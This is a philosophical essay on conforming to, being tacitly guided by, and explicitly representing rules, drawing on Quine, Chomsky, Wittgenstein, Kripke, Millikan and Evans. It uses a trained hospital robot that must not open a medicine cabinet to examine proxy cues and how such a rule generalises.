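# Following a Rule Without Representing It: Tacit Rules in Minds and Neural Networks

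## Conforming to a rule, being guided by it and representing it

People and machines often behave as a rule prescribes without being able to state it. Native speakers of English make verbs agree with their subjects, yet few of them could write out the grammar that describes their speech. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical connection strengths adjusted over many examples, can learn to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs although no programmer gave it a rule for doing so. In the 1960s the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed that every speaker unconsciously knows the grammar of her language. Philosophers and linguists have argued ever since about whether an agent that behaves this way has the rule itself in some hidden form or only habits whose results the rule happens to describe.

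The dispute matters in practice when a rule sets a boundary that an agent must not cross. Could trained habits alone keep the agent reliably within the boundary, even if it did not represent the rule, where the boundary lies or what would happen if it crossed?

Suppose a hospital robot opens cupboards and drawers all day to put supplies away, but must never open the medicine cabinet. Its builders never programmed in this rule. Instead, they penalized the robot during training each time its arm moved to the cabinet door, until the arm stopped going there. In a year on the ward, the robot has not opened the cabinet once. Several different mechanisms inside it could explain this record, and they give different grounds for trusting it to leave the cabinet closed next year.

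### Fitting and guiding

The American philosopher Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two boys' schools in Denmark. One teaches English from an old-fashioned grammar modelled on Latin, the other from a streamlined grammar by the linguist Otto Jespersen. The two grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning they pick out the same infinite set of sentences as correct, and in the end all the boys talk alike. Both grammars fit every boy's speech, because both describe it truly. But each grammar guides only the boys who learned it, because it is a cause of their speech alone. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers, without guiding them.

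Behaviour fits, or conforms to, a rule when it matches the rule, whatever produces it. This condition is so weak that falling bodies meet it with respect to the law of falling bodies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist who rounds a corner in accordance with a complicated set of physical equations, which she doesn't need to know to keep her balance. De Sousa (1991), in *Does the Eye Know Calculus?*, gives one of the rules she satisfies, taken from the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird: turn the handlebars so that the curvature of your path is proportional to your angle of unbalance divided by the square of your speed. At the same angle and twice the speed, the rider must steer a curve only a quarter as tight. Competent cyclists do this routinely, though hardly any of them have heard of the formula.

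Conformity is only a match between behaviour and a description, so several descriptions can match the same behaviour. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) gives the example of a network that classifies cats and dogs correctly. Its answers conform equally well to the rule that pointy ears mean cat and floppy ears mean dog, and to a rule about slitted and round pupils. Testing the network on a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would show which rule fits better, but Budding points out that this only improves the description of the behaviour and identifies no cause inside the network. Similarly, the robot's behaviour during its year on the ward conforms to "never open the medicine cabinet", and also to "never open a door with a red cross on it" if the cabinet has the only such door on the ward.

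A system can conform to a rule perfectly even when the rule plays no part in producing its behavior. In his chapter in Barber (2003), *Epistemology of Language*, Michael Devitt distinguishes structure rules, which determine what counts as a proper output, from processing rules, which govern how a system produces its outputs. He imagines a machine that takes in well-formed formulas of logic and derives further formulas from them. Everything it prints conforms to the rules for building formulas, but the machine operates by rules of inference. Similarly, biologists know the structure rule by which a returning honeybee's dance indicates the direction of food. The angle between the bee's run and the vertical equals the angle between the direction of the food and the direction of the sun. How bees do this was still unknown when Devitt wrote. A hospital robot whose arm was too short to reach the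 cabinet's handle would also never violate the prohibition, for reasons unrelated to it.

Quine held that an agent who conforms to a rule is guided by it only if the rule causes the behaviour and the agent knows the rule and can state it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the argument for linking these conditions is that a rule someone follows must be part of the explanation of what she does, that it explains her behaviour as a cause, and that it can be a cause only if she knows it or somehow has it present to mind. On this view, a pigeon conditioned to peck at a key has not learned to follow any rule.

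The last step of that argument is open to doubt. In *Understanding "Rules"*, Hahn and Chater (1998) compare two drivers who stop at a red light, one because he knows the traffic regulations and the other, who is unaware of them, because the pretty colour intrigues him. The drivers differ in what causes them to stop, and this difference doesn't depend on whether either can put his reason into words. Hahn and Chater therefore accept that a rule can guide an agent who has no conscious access to it. They still require that the agent contain a representation of the rule, in a suitable format, and that this representation cause the behaviour.

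Chomsky's speakers are at a "midpoint" between merely fitting a rule and overtly following it, and Quine distrusted the idea of such a midpoint. Two equivalent grammars permit exactly the same sentences, so a speaker's judgements about which sentences are grammatical cannot show which grammar she implicitly has in mind. Quine did not rule the idea out, but he wanted its defenders to point to some further observable difference, such as a readiness to accept certain inferences or transformations of a sentence and reject others. According to King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, the general view is that Chomsky met this challenge, though King thinks he did not. Quine's demand seems fair for speakers whom a linguist can only question. A machine can provide more evidence, because an engineer can alter a part and see which behaviour changes.

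If the midpoint is real, an agent can stand in any of three relations to a rule. It conforms to the rule if its behaviour matches, whatever its internal structure, as with the robot whose arm is too short. In tacit guidance, an internal structure corresponding to the rule causes the matching behaviour, but no stored item states the rule. For example, training might have left the robot with a single mechanism that holds its arm back from every kind of medicine cabinet. The philosopher Martin Davies calls such a structure tacit knowledge. In explicit representation, a stored item states the rule and the agent consults it when acting, as when the robot's control program reads a line of text before each arm movement. Tacit guidance and explicit representation both count as rule guidance because, in each, something in the agent that corresponds to the rule causes the behaviour to match it. Quine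 used "guidance" more strictly, only for agents that can also state the rule.

### Dispositions and representations

A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar is disposed to dissolve in water even while it sits dry in the bowl. The conditions are part of the definition. Chomsky had complained that talk of verbal dispositions was empty because, on the evidence, he was as likely to produce a given Japanese sentence as a given English one. Quine replied that solubility would be just as empty if it meant the absolute probability of dissolving, with no mention of water. By verbal dispositions he meant how a speaker responds when someone offers a sentence for assent or dissent. Similarly, the statement that the ward robot is disposed to leave the cabinet shut is incomplete until someone specifies when, such as on an ordinary round or when a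 nurse orders it to fetch morphine.

A representation is a state inside an agent that stands for something, such as an object, a fact or an instruction, and that the agent's further processing uses in that role. Opinions differ widely on what a system needs in order to have one. De Sousa notes that some researchers in artificial intelligence ascribe beliefs to thermostats, while the philosopher John Searle denied that any computer could have genuine representations. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) offers a workable standard for beliefs and knowledge. It requires the system to contain a representation of the world that the system can use as a premise in reasoning and that evidence can count for or against.

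Cummins applies this standard to a chess program that brings its queen out too early. In an anecdote from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a rival designer remarked that the program "thinks it should get its queen out early". Suppose the program contains the instruction to deploy the queen if it is early in the game. On an ordinary computer this instruction sits in a file, so the rule is written down in the machine. But the file is read by the interpreter, the software that turns program text into operations. The resulting chess player never looks the rule up and cannot use it as a premise or weigh it against evidence. It represents the positions of the pieces but only executes the rule about the queen. Engineers could also wire the same player directly into circuits. It would make the same moves, but the rule would not be written down anywhere in the machine. Cummins calls such a rule "embodied".

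Devitt, in Barber, makes the same point with a simple mechanical calculator, which embodies the rules of arithmetic without representing them. Its wheels carry a one when a column passes nine, but it contains no instruction for carrying.

The queen could also come out early without any instruction about queens. Cummins supposes that the program considers low-ranked pieces first, moves on to higher-ranked ones only when it has found no acceptable move, and scores moves heavily for aggression. Few moves are aggressive at the start of a game, so the search continues until it reaches the queen. An observer who saw only the games could not tell this player from the one with the instruction. Hahn and Chater warn that almost any behaviour will look rule-based at some level of description, because systems of if-then rules can carry out any computation. A claim that an agent represents a rule therefore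 has to name the level it is about.

Conscious knowledge is a separate matter. Steiner observes in *Mental Explicitness* that most of what the visual system processes can never become conscious. A representation can therefore exist in a system without the system's explicitly knowing what it represents. De Sousa cites experiments from 1973 by James Lackner and Merrill Garrett, who played different speech into each of a listener's ears. Words played to the ear the listener ignored still helped settle the meaning of ambiguous speech in the other ear, though he was not aware of them. Conversely, a person can know a rule consciously without being guided by it. A cyclist who has read Johnson-Laird's formula can recite it, but she can't use it in that form and stays upright by other means. A rule can also be both built in and explicitly represented. A manufacturer could burn the sentence "do not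 open the medicine cabinet" into a chip that the robot reads before every movement, and nothing in the robot would need to be conscious.

### The rule, the place of the boundary and the consequences

An agent that "represents the boundary" might represent one or more of three things. The first is the rule, here the prohibition on opening the medicine cabinet. The second is the place of the boundary, meaning the line between the acts that the rule forbids and the acts that it allows, which includes whether the prohibition extends to the refrigerator where the nurses keep insulin. The third is the consequences of crossing, such as a patient swallowing the wrong drug. De Sousa distinguishes representations that are supposed to match the world, such as beliefs, from representations that the world is supposed to come to match, such as instructions. A rule is an instruction, while the boundary's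 place and the consequences of crossing are matters of fact, and an agent can represent an instruction without representing the facts needed to explain or apply it.

Cummins gives an example from appliance repair. An expert may work from the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out if it is plugged in", which doesn't include the reason for checking. A novice may have only the belief that an unplugged appliance will not start, and must reason from there to checking the plug. This extra reasoning makes the novice slower and liable to different mistakes.

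Variants of the robot pull all three apart:

- Its memory holds the sentence "never open the medicine cabinet", and it checks the sentence before each movement, but it cannot tell the medicine cabinet from the other thirty doors on the ward and has no information about what drugs do. It has the rule alone. It would obey if a nurse pointed to the right door, and without her it may break the rule by accident.
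- It has a floor plan with the medicine cabinet marked to the centimetre, because it has to steer a trolley round it. No stored item forbids opening the cabinet or predicts what would follow. This robot has only the place of the boundary, and if it leaves the door shut, the plan is not the reason.
- It can predict that patients who get hold of loose drugs may poison themselves, but it has no instruction to prevent this and cannot tell which door has drugs behind it. It has only the consequences.

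The trained robot may have none of the three. Suppose its training taught it only to draw back its arm when a red cross comes into the camera's view. The cross is then a proxy cue, a feature that usually accompanies the boundary and that the robot responds to instead of the boundary itself. Such a robot could have a perfect record, but whether it is reliable depends on what we mean by "reliable".

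### What "reliably" could mean

The least demanding sense covers only familiar cases, in which the robot passes the same cabinet on the same ward on an ordinary round. Even here, the standard is stricter than the one linguists apply to a speaker's competence. They separate competence, which is what her capacity would yield under ideal conditions, from performance, which is what she actually does, including slips of the tongue. A theory of competence ignores the slips, much as a theory of horseshoes, in Devitt's comparison, ignores the ones that a blacksmith botches. A hospital cannot ignore the robot's slips, because a robot that passes the cabinet two hundred times a day and errs once in ten thousand passes opens the door about every seven weeks.

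Conforming reliably in new cases is a different achievement. The robot moves to another ward, where the medicine cabinet is wider and has a sliding door but still bears a red cross. A robot that responds to the cross will pass this test, and an observer may conclude that it has grasped the prohibition in general. Budding gives an example of how such a success can mislead. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found that an image classifier that labelled pictures of horses correctly was relying on a watermark present in all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier's good score on them had not exposed the problem.

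A competing goal also tests whether the robot's tendency to draw back is stronger than its tendency to reach. For example, a nurse might need bandages at once when the robot's training has rewarded fast delivery and the only packet in sight is behind the glass of the medicine cabinet. A year in which nobody made such a request gives almost no evidence about which tendency would be stronger, because the robot was acting under other conditions.

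Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent was trained in and those it now meets. It makes a proxy cue least reliable when it separates the cue from the boundary. Cummins describes directions to his house that use parked cars as landmarks: "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon." The directions don't represent where the house is. They work on most evenings because the neighbours are home by half past six and park in front of their own doors, but if the cars have moved, the visitor may end up at the bus depot. Similarly, if the hospital repaints its medicine cabinet and puts red crosses on the first-aid boxes, the robot with the trained reaction will avoid the boxes and may open the cabinet.

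A robot that represents the boundary's location on a floor plan can still go wrong, for example when porters move the cabinet overnight. But its error is easier to repair. One new entry corrects the plan, and a robot that updates its plan from evidence could make the entry itself when it finds a bare wall. The robot that reacts to crosses has no entry to correct, and it doesn't react to a bare wall.

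## Why not every rule can be represented, and which rule a disposition follows

Suppose a robot merely reacts to red crosses, so its builders store the sentence "never open the medicine cabinet" and have the control program read it before every movement. The sentence has no effect unless something in the robot uses it, together with a camera image of a door, to keep the arm still. If that step also required a stored rule, the builders would have to store that rule too, then another for applying it, and so on.

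### The regress

One version of this argument is about logic. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), a tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid:

- (A) If two things each equal a third, they also equal one another.
- (B) Two sides of a particular triangle each equal some third thing.

Achilles wants the tortoise to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise points out that a reader could accept the premises A and B and still not accept that Z follows from them. So Achilles asks it to grant a further statement, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C. But a reader could accept A, B and C and still not accept that Z follows from them. Achilles therefore needs D, which says that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then E, and so on without end.

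Achilles' mistake is to treat a rule for drawing conclusions as another premise. He can keep adding true statements that the step to the conclusion is allowed, but someone still has to take that step.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945) used the argument against the view that an act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a proposition about how to act, such as a maxim or a recipe. But people can also consider a maxim well or badly. A chess player, for example, has to pick the maxim that suits the position and see how it applies. Considering a maxim intelligently would therefore require first considering another proposition, and so on, and no intelligent act could ever begin. People do act intelligently, so the view is false. Ryle compared the regress to an economy in which people can only borrow money and nobody owns any, so nobody can get a loan.

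He found a second regress in the step from knowing a maxim to acting on it. Suppose a clever chess player tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays stupidly, because he doesn't see which one applies to the position or how to use it. Further maxims about applying maxims wouldn't help, because he would have the same trouble applying those.

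Ryle dismissed the idea that skilled people consult their rules unconsciously. He called it a "shuffle", because a fool could have the same unconscious knowledge and still not know how to use it. Julia Tanney defends him in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*. She argues that if a hidden mental mechanism applies the rule, the mechanism's own success remains unexplained. This seems right about theories that try to explain intelligence by adding more consultation, but it is less of a problem for an engineer. The circuits of a processor running a chess program respond to each instruction in a fixed way, without looking up further instructions for carrying it out, and anyone can trace the wiring to see why they succeed. Tanney doubts that such a mechanical process is really thinking, but an engineer only needs it to work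 reliably.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) extends the argument to all rules. A teacher trains a pupil to continue the series "+2" and tests him on numbers up to 1000. Beyond 1000 the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. He naturally understands the instruction as we would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He may take any further explanation in an unexpected way too. If a rule guided people only through an interpretation, that interpretation would itself need interpreting, and any action could be interpreted as agreeing with the rule. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. This grasp shows in what people call obeying the rule or going against it. When reasons run out, he writes, "I obey the rule blindly." Walkers follow a signpost because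 they were trained to react to it in a particular way. He adds that the training explains only how they came to do so, and that a person follows a signpost only where there is a custom of using signposts.

All these arguments start from the assumption that following a rule always requires consulting another represented rule, and they show that this leads to an endless series. Some rule-following must therefore rest on no further represented rule. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, claims no more than this when he concludes that we can exercise "some skills, at least" without guiding instructions. The arguments don't establish that any particular rule can go unrepresented. Similarly, in Ryle's economy somebody must own money if anyone is to borrow it, but the baker may own none. The robot's builders could store the prohibition, a rule for recognizing medicine cabinets and a rule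 for applying that rule, and stop at any depth, provided that the last layer works without a further rule. The regress leaves open whether the prohibition itself could be part of that last layer, and how well it would hold there.

Philosophers also dispute whether the bottom layer follows rules at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains Paul Boghossian's argument that following a rule involves inferring what it requires in the present case. Inference is itself rule-following, so the regress starts again. Crispin Wright, on similar grounds, concluded that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us. Alexander Miller replies that someone trained in a practice goes straight from accepting the rule to applying it, with no inference in between. If Wright is correct, the bottom layer consists only of dispositions, and it is unclear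 what makes a disposition a case of following one rule rather than another.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke raised this problem in a book on Wittgenstein in 1982. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets out his example. Suppose that every number Jones has ever added was smaller than 57, and that someone now asks her for 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because in the past she used "plus" for a different function, which he calls "quus":

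x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum Jones has done fits both functions. For example, 20 and 30 make 50 on either. The sceptic wants to know what fact about her made "plus" stand for addition. He isn't questioning her memory or her arithmetic, and he agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. She may remember giving herself a general instruction, but its words can also be given deviant readings. An answer has to identify the fact and show why it justifies her in saying 125. If no fact about Jones's past can do this, no fact about her present can either, and it seems that nobody means anything by any word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable".

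The natural candidate is Jones's disposition to answer 125, which she had all along although nobody had asked her. A disposition is a better candidate than her record because it covers questions that never came up. Kripke made three objections to this proposal.

First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she took them in, so she has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can then redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and her dispositions fit both functions again. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that can never arise. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian answers that we can imagine the glass there without changing the glass. To imagine Jones adding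 the longest numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe, and what she would do with such a brain shows nothing about her actual dispositions.

Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Smith regularly forgets to carry, and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If his dispositions fix what he means by "plus", then he means a function that gives 28 for 19 and 19, and he has made no mistake.

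Third, Jones's disposition determines only what she will say, not what she should say under the rule. If she means addition, she should answer 125 even on a day when she is tired and disposed to answer 115. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning itself implies an "ought", and Boghossian is among those who have criticized the idea. But most accept that there is a difference between using a word correctly and using it incorrectly, and Smith's case shows that a simple disposition doesn't provide that difference.

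### White cabinets and medicine cabinets

Suppose the medicine cabinet was the only white cabinet on the ward where the robot trained. The robot's record then fits "never open the medicine cabinet" and "never open white cabinets" equally well. The builders can partly settle which rule its disposition follows by bringing in a white linen cabinet and a grey medicine cabinet and sending the robot to fetch something from each. If it leaves the linen cabinet closed but opens the medicine cabinet, its disposition fits the colour rule.

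Kripke's objections apply to whatever the builders find. The builders can't test every cabinet in every light. Suppose too that the robot opens a white cabinet once in ten thousand passes, when sun glares off the door. It may be following "never open white cabinets" and lapsing, or it may be following "never open white cabinets except in glare" perfectly. The disposition fits the second rule better, because the disposition includes the lapses.

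The hospital doesn't need to know which rule the robot follows to identify a violation, because its own rule forbids any opening of the medicine cabinet. Someone who knew all the robot's dispositions could also predict every violation without settling what its rule was. But the builders have only a sample of its behaviour, so they have to decide which failures are lapses and which result from the robot following its rule. If the robot opened the grey cabinet because of a lapse, they should look for a fault, but if it was following the colour rule, there is no fault to find and it will open the next grey medicine cabinet too.

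### What could make one rule the robot's rule

One reply to Kripke counts only the responses that an agent gives under good conditions. In Jared Warren's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy examines, Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her thinking, and her disposition is stable if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she faces more questions. But a sober Jones who always gives the sum might still mean some quus-like function, and so answer wrongly wherever that function differs from addition. To rule this out, it seems Warren would have to add that she means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

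This reply is easy to apply to a trained network, up to a point. The builders can define normal conditions as a clean lens, sound motors and ordinary light, without mentioning any rule about cabinets. The times the robot opens a cabinet in glare then count as lapses. But the robot opens the grey medicine cabinet even when it is working perfectly. The builders could call grey cabinets abnormal too, but only because they had already decided that the rule was about medicines.

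David Lewis proposed to break such ties by favouring the more natural candidate. Addition is a more eligible meaning than quaddition because it does the same thing for all numbers, large or small. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. In the robot's case, the test would count against the rule with the exception for glare. It might also favour the wrong one of the two remaining rules, since being white is a simpler property than being a place for medicines.

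The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, looked to evolutionary history instead. Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one spot and darts off to intercept passing females. The angle of its turn equals the angle of the target's image on its retina, minus a tenth of the image's angular velocity, plus or minus 180 degrees. If the image is at 60 degrees and moving at 100 degrees per second, the fly turns through 130 degrees. The fly is very unlikely to calculate this from an inner representation of the rule, but Millikan holds that it still follows the rule, because the mechanism behind its turns spread through the species by making its ancestors turn this way and so catch females.

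She then constructs a hoverfly version of quus. She supposes that no female ever crossed a male's retina at 500 to 510 degrees per second. Every successful chase then also fits the "quoverfly" rule, which is the same as the plain rule except that the fly does nothing at those velocities. The exception never helped an ancestor catch a female, so it is not part of why the mechanism survived. Even if all normal hoverflies had a blind spot in that range, so that their dispositions fitted the quoverfly rule exactly, their function would still be to follow the plain rule, and they would fail at it in the blind spot.

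Millikan's account thus provides a standard that behaviour can fall short of, which dispositions alone do not. But, as she acknowledges, she has to assume that the quoverfly rule really is the plain rule with something added, and this depends on a distinction between natural and artificial properties much like Lewis's. She also leaves it to psychologists to work out how evolved ways of learning, together with arithmetic lessons, result in people meaning addition.

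Her account of learned rules comes closest to the robot. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating soap will afterwards refuse anything that tastes of soap. An inborn mechanism has the function of making rats avoid tastes that preceded illness, so this rat acquires the function of avoiding soap, even if no rat has eaten soap before and even if an infection made this one ill.

Penalties did for the robot roughly what illness does for the rat. Training kept the changes to the network that reduced penalties, so we can ask which rule the robot had to conform to in order to avoid them. Suppose the training program issued a penalty whenever the arm approached the place where the drugs were. The arm would then have been penalised for approaching a grey medicine cabinet but not a white linen cabinet, so the colour is irrelevant to the explanation, and the robot's function is to stay out of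 the medicine cabinet. But if the program issued penalties whenever the arm came near certain coordinates on the wall, the same reasoning gives "never reach for that spot", and the rule about medicines exists only in the builders' intentions. The account also may not extend to networks, because Millikan's functions come from the history of organisms that reproduce, and connection strengths don't reproduce. To apply her account to a network, we must either count repeated adjustment as a kind of selection or derive the robot's function from what its builders wanted.

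Even if the extension works, having a function doesn't guarantee performing it. Sperm have the function of reaching an ovum, and very few do. Millikan separates the hoverfly's proximal rule, which concerns the image on its retina, from its distal rule, which is to catch females. The fly is worse at following the distal rule, because catching a female also depends on conditions outside its body, such as the wind and whether passing females are of normal size and speed. Similarly, a robot whose proximal rule was "draw back from white doors" would stay out of the medicines only where the hospital kept them behind white doors. Millikan's account lets us say that the robot fails by its own standard when it opens the grey medicine cabinet, but having that standard doesn't make the failure less likely. An engineer also couldn't discover the standard by examining the network alone. According to lecture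 notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Millikan and Kripke both look outside the individual for what makes "plus" mean addition.

Philip Pettit's 1990 account combines a disposition with a way of handling disagreement. A few examples leave a person inclined to go on in a certain way, but she doesn't treat every inclination as correct. If her verdict today conflicts with yesterday's, or with someone else's, she supposes that something interfered with one of them and tries to find out what. Her rule is the one her inclination fits when nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes the account as non-reductionist, meaning that it doesn't explain rule-following in more basic terms, and adds that it requires interaction with other people in at least some cases. The account doesn't give Kripke's sceptic the kind of fact a reductive theory promises, because the person must already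 be trying to get something right. It also seems to depend on disagreements, which won't arise among people who all share the same deviant inclination.

A robot whose connections are fixed after training does nothing of this kind. It may stop at a door on Monday and open it on Tuesday without registering a conflict. Ryle drew a related contrast between a circus seal, which a trainer drills to perform tricks, and a recruit learning to shoot, who learns what mistakes are and how to correct them. The robot is like the seal. It would be more like the recruit if it recorded the cases in which its response differed from a nurse's, looked for the cause and changed its later responses accordingly.

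In his own proposal, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, Kripke gives up the search for a fact about Jones. He holds that we may say she means addition if her answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases. Such judgments are useful, for example when we need a grocer to count out five apples. Boghossian objects that if there are no facts about which rules people follow, there are also none about whether we are following this rule for talking about Jones. Millikan objects instead that disagreeing with other people is not the same as being wrong. In jackstraws, a player tries to lift one straw from a pile without moving the rest, and whether she succeeds doesn't depend on what the other players think.

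Community agreement is the easiest of these replies to apply to a network, because it requires only that the robot behave in ways people can compare with their own behaviour. The nurses can say that the robot follows their rule as long as it stops where they would. But their agreement is good evidence only if it covers cases where the candidate rules call for different behaviour, and a year on a ward where the only white cabinet holds the medicines includes no such case. Agreement among robots would be even weaker evidence, because a thousand copies of one network would all stop at the same white doors.

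## Tacit knowledge: from Chomsky's competence to a test of inner causes

Linguists face a problem much like the robot builders'. Speakers sometimes fail on sentences that their grammar allows, and linguists have to decide whether these failures count against the grammar or come from something else in the speaker.

### Competence and performance

English lets a speaker put a clause in the middle of a sentence, straight after the subject, as in "The rat the cat bit died." Linguists call this centre-embedding. The same rule can apply to the new clause's subject, which gives "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." Most listeners can't make sense of this second example, although no rule of English limits a speaker to one such clause. They can easily follow the same content in "The dog chased the cat that bit the rat that died." The difficulty seems to be that the listener must hold three subjects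 in memory before the first verb arrives.

Chomsky argued that speakers have the rule for embedding one clause inside another as part of their competence, but that limited memory keeps them from using it fully in performance. Given a pencil and enough time, a speaker can work out "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died" by pairing the last noun with the first verb and moving outwards, to find that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. The pencil only supplements her memory, which suggests that she already knew the grammar.

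### Whether speakers know their grammar

Chomsky described competence as knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several arguments for taking this literally. In one, from the philosopher Ernest LePore, Cinderella starts to run because Arabella shouts "It's almost midnight!" To explain this, we have to credit Cinderella with a belief about what the sentence means, because she would not run if she heard the same words but knew no English. This argument covers only beliefs about what whole sentences mean. Another argument is that people understand sentences they have never met before. They can't have learned each meaning in advance, so they presumably derive it from what they know about the words and how to combine them.

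Other arguments are weaker. Some theorists think a child learns language by forming and testing hypotheses about it, which she could not do without knowledge of grammatical categories. But she might stop using this knowledge once she is fluent. Jerry Fodor argued that if engineers built a robot that snapped its fingers exactly as Ruth does, by running through a list of instructions, we could conclude that Ruth tacitly knows those instructions, since similar effects have similar causes. But the boys in Quine's two Danish schools ended up speaking alike after learning different grammars, so similar effects can have different causes.

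Stich (1971), in *What Every Speaker Knows*, asked what every speaker of a language knows and answered, "Nothing, or at least nothing interesting." He agreed that speakers know how to speak, but denied that they need to know any facts about particular sentences, the rules of their language or the features that all human grammars share. Someone who knows a fact in the ordinary way has usually thought about it, will state it if asked, and can at least understand a statement of it. Few speakers meet any of these conditions for the rule that relates active sentences to passive ones.

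Thomas Nagel had suggested that speakers recognize such rules "from the inside" when they read an accurate statement of them, much as a patient in psychoanalysis comes to acknowledge a repressed feeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stich doubted this would happen often, because most of the rules are too abstract and technical.

A theory can describe someone accurately even if she doesn't know the theory, as the steering formula describes the cyclist. Stich made the same point about grammars, but he allowed that we might still have to say that speakers know the grammar if something couldn't be explained otherwise. The argument from new sentences is that, without such knowledge, we couldn't explain how speakers understand sentences they have never heard. But it may show only that speakers need some inner structure that links the meanings of sentences to the meanings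 of words.

The philosopher Gareth Evans argued in 1981 that such a structure would not be a belief. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains Evans's reasoning with a rat that avoids a food that once made it ill. A person who believes the food is poisonous can keep the food from her family, take small daily doses to build up resistance, or swallow just enough to get out of an obligation, depending on her other beliefs and what she wants. The rat can only avoid the food, so calling its state a belief adds nothing to saying that it is disposed to avoid the food. A speaker's grasp of a grammatical rule is like the rat's state because it is used only for speaking and understanding. Evans still called this grasp tacit knowledge, but held that it was a different kind of state from ordinary belief or knowledge.

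In *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, Waights Hickman (2020) disagrees about meaning. She argues that speakers choose and interpret words for reasons, and that a fact can be someone's reason only if that person knows it. She concludes that speakers must have knowledge of meaning that they can reason with, even where they can't put it into words. She calls such knowledge implicit and keeps "tacit" for states that can't be used in reasoning. Her case seems strong for word choice, which people often discuss and defend, but it is harder to see how a speaker could reason with the rule for centre-embedding.

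The same question applies to the ward robot. If it believed that the medicine cabinet was off limits, it could warn a porter away or refuse an errand to the cabinet. If its training left only a mechanism that keeps its arm away from the cabinet, it would do neither, however well the mechanism worked.

Michael Devitt avoids attributing beliefs about grammar by treating linguistic competence as a skill. A grammar consists of what he calls structure rules. On his view, a speaker's processing may embody these rules, as a calculator embodies the rules of arithmetic, or it may produce the same sentences by different rules. Waights Hickman objects that Devitt takes Chomsky's "competence" to mean the processing mechanisms, a reading Chomsky explicitly rejected. But to know whether a pattern of behaviour will last, we need to know about the mechanisms, because a description of what a speaker knows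 isn't enough to predict when she will fail.

### Slips and missing rules

Suppose a speaker says, "The key to the cabinets are lost." She may follow the rule that a verb agrees with its subject, here "key", and have slipped this time. Or perhaps she has never followed that rule and just makes verbs agree with the nearest noun. That habit would give the right result most of the time, since the nearest noun is usually the subject.

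When someone breaks a rule she knows in the ordinary way, we can explain the slip by saying that she knew the rule but didn't think of it. Evans denied that this explanation works for tacit knowledge, in a passage that Tim Thornton quotes in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020). A speaker doesn't bring a tacit rule to mind even when she speaks correctly, so failing to think of it can't explain her slip. Instead, the structure responsible for agreement must have been present, and something must have interfered with it.

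If something interfered, her errors should depend on it. She should make more of them when she is tired or hurried, and notice them when she reads the sentence back. If she follows the nearest-noun rule, she should make the same error even when she is rested, wherever the nearest noun and the subject differ in number. Similarly, shading the camera should stop the robot from opening a cabinet in glare, but it will make no difference to a robot that opens every grey medicine cabinet because it was trained to avoid white ones.

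Stich compares linguists, who may at first leave slips out of a grammar, to physicists, who leave deviations out of the theory of ideal gases, and holds that both must eventually explain what they left out. If linguists could dismiss any error as a failure of performance without explaining it, no evidence would ever count against a grammar.

### A language of a hundred sentences

To say that a structure was present but failed, we need to know what it is for an inner structure to correspond to a rule. Evans worked this out for a small language with ten names and ten predicates. Each of its 100 sentences consists of one name and one predicate, such as "John is bald".

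One theory of the language simply lists the meanings of all 100 sentences. Another has twenty-one axioms, or basic principles. Ten assign a bearer to each name, ten give the condition for each predicate to apply to something, and the last makes a sentence true if the bearer of the name meets the predicate's condition. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker's understanding fits both equally well. This is Quine's problem of equivalent grammars on a small scale.

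Evans solved it by looking at causes. He used "disposition" to mean the underlying state that produces a pattern of responses. The list fits a speaker who has 100 such states, one for each sentence. The theory with axioms fits a speaker who has twenty, one for each word. Two of these states produce her response to any sentence, and each state helps to produce her responses to ten sentences. For example, when she hears "John" combined with any predicate she understands, her state for "John" leads her to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John meets the predicate's condition.

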